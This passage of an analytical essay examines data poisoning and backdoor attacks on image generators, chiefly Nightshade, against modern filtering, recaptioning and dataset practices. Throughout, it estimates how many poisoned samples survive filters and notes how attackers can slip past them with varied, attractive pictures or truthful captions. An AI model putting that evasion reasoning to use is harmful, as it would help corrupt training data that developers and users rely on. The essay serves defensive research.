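Newer web crawls give attackers more opportunity to plant poisoned images. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) drew on billions of images from photography platforms, the web and internal collections. Its filters became stricter at each stage of training, so a poisoned image may pass the early filters but fail the later ones.

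Heavy filtering raises the number of pictures an attacker has to supply. *MONET* kept about 3.6% of its raw pairs. If its filters had removed poisoned and clean pictures at the same rate, an attacker would have needed about 56,000 poisoned samples in the raw collection for 2,000 to survive. But these filters remove poor-quality pictures, duplicates and unsafe content, and an attacker can avoid most of this filtering by posting varied, attractive pictures.

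Some filters also check whether the caption fits the image. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes such a check in the pipeline for the generator Qwen-Image. This kind of check should stop most openly mislabelled pictures, but Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade's truthful captions mostly pass.

Many trainers now replace the captions as well. *Lens* (2026) reports that small test models trained on detailed, machine-written captions produced better images than those trained on the alternatives. Recaptioning removes hidden triggers planted in captions, because a captioning model would not normally produce an invisible character. It does less against Nightshade, whose altered pictures kept most of their effect when Shan and colleagues recaptioned them with BLIP. However, the attacker no longer controls the wording, and Nightshade is effective partly because its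 captions centre on one concept. A long description of a dog, a sofa and the light from a window might weaken it.

Recaptioning also doesn't always replace every original caption. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* kept original captions that matched their pictures well and chose at random between the original and the new one. This was meant to let users type keywords such as "high quality" and "4k", which captioning models rarely write. Jang and colleagues had tied their hidden logo to almost the same phrase.

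Any one concept still accounts for only a small share of the training data, a property called concept sparsity. *Mage-Flow* (2026) cut about 10 billion raw pairs to 1.3 billion and added pictures of rare concepts, but a few kinds of subject still dominated the resulting dataset. The added pictures mean that an attacker has to outweigh more clean data for rare concepts, which had been the easiest to attack.

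Openly licensed pictures are another source of training data. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) combines 326 million pairs, some from Creative Commons collections, with 48 million synthetic images. Artists who object to AI training are unlikely to release altered pictures under an open licence, but a malicious uploader could. Synthetic images avoid poison from the web, but they can pass on faults from the generator that made them, as happened with the logos in Jang and colleagues' work.

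The models have changed too. *Nightshade* tested its attack on diffusion models from 2023 or earlier, and in Stable Diffusion the attack shifts the latent on which the denoiser trains. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* instead converts each picture into a series of codes from a fixed list and learns to predict them. A slight change to a picture might leave its codes unchanged or switch some of them to quite different ones. Nightshade's success across four older models is some evidence that the attack could work on this design, but it isn't conclusive.

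### Nightshade in use

The University of Chicago team released Nightshade on January 18, 2024. People downloaded it more than 250,000 times in five days, according to DailyAI's *Nightshade registers 250,000+ downloads within days of release* (2024). Ben Zhao, one of its developers, told VentureBeat that the team had not traced the downloads' locations, but that social media reactions suggested its users were all over the world.

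Downloads don't measure how much poison has reached model developers. Some people try a program once, and others post their pictures where scrapers don't collect them. If each of the 250,000 downloads had led to one altered picture, spread evenly over the 22,833 words in LAION-Aesthetic's captions, each word would have received about 11 pictures. Popular subjects would get more, but people working separately can't easily concentrate their samples on one concept.

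Zhao describes Nightshade as a way to protect copyright. He told the University of Chicago Magazine that once 500 prompts have been poisoned, a model can generate only random pixels. This fits his team's experiments, in which 500 attacks used 50,000 poisoned samples. These were added to 100,000 other pairs, so they made up a third of the training data in that update. With 100 million other pairs, the same share would require 50 million poisoned samples. Even at 2,000 samples per concept, 500 attacks would require a million.

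In The Markup's *Meet Nightshade, a tool empowering artists to fight back against AI* (2023), lead developer Shawn Shan described the tool as an incentive for companies to work with artists. This more modest aim would only require Nightshade to add enough risk or extra work to make licensed pictures more attractive, even if no model collapsed.

TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* argues that commercial systems are considerably harder to poison because companies filter and review their data. The LightShed researchers say in a University of Cambridge article that Nightshade and Glaze can't reliably stop models from training on artists' work. Their method detects and removes the alterations these tools make to images. Experts quoted by Scientific American warn that such tools won't protect artists' livelihoods in the long term.

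The usual filters weren't designed to find Nightshade, which weakens the argument that filtering protects models from it. LightShed is the more serious problem for artists, because it leaves one extra processing step as the only deterrent.

There seems to be no public report of Nightshade corrupting a deployed image generator. This is only weak evidence that deployed models are safe, because a company that found a damaged model in testing could discard it without saying so, and users who get a strange picture may blame the generator's ordinary faults. The lack of reports isn't evidence of hidden damage either, since too few altered pictures may have reached any one training run to corrupt the model.

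For trigger backdoors, a lack of reports would be even weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred, because the attacker wants the model to pass as normal. Chen, Li and colleagues tested poisoned plug-ins on two real sharing sites and showed that such files can go undetected, but they did not show that criminals have uploaded any.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks by searching Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. The only match was a domain reseller that served advertisements. Their check covered one method of attack in two datasets, and their last copy of LAION-400M dated from August 2022.

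Researchers could now run a detector such as LightShed on an open dataset like *MONET* and count the altered pictures. A low count would partly reflect the age of *MONET*'s lists, so they would also need to test pictures from a recent web crawl.
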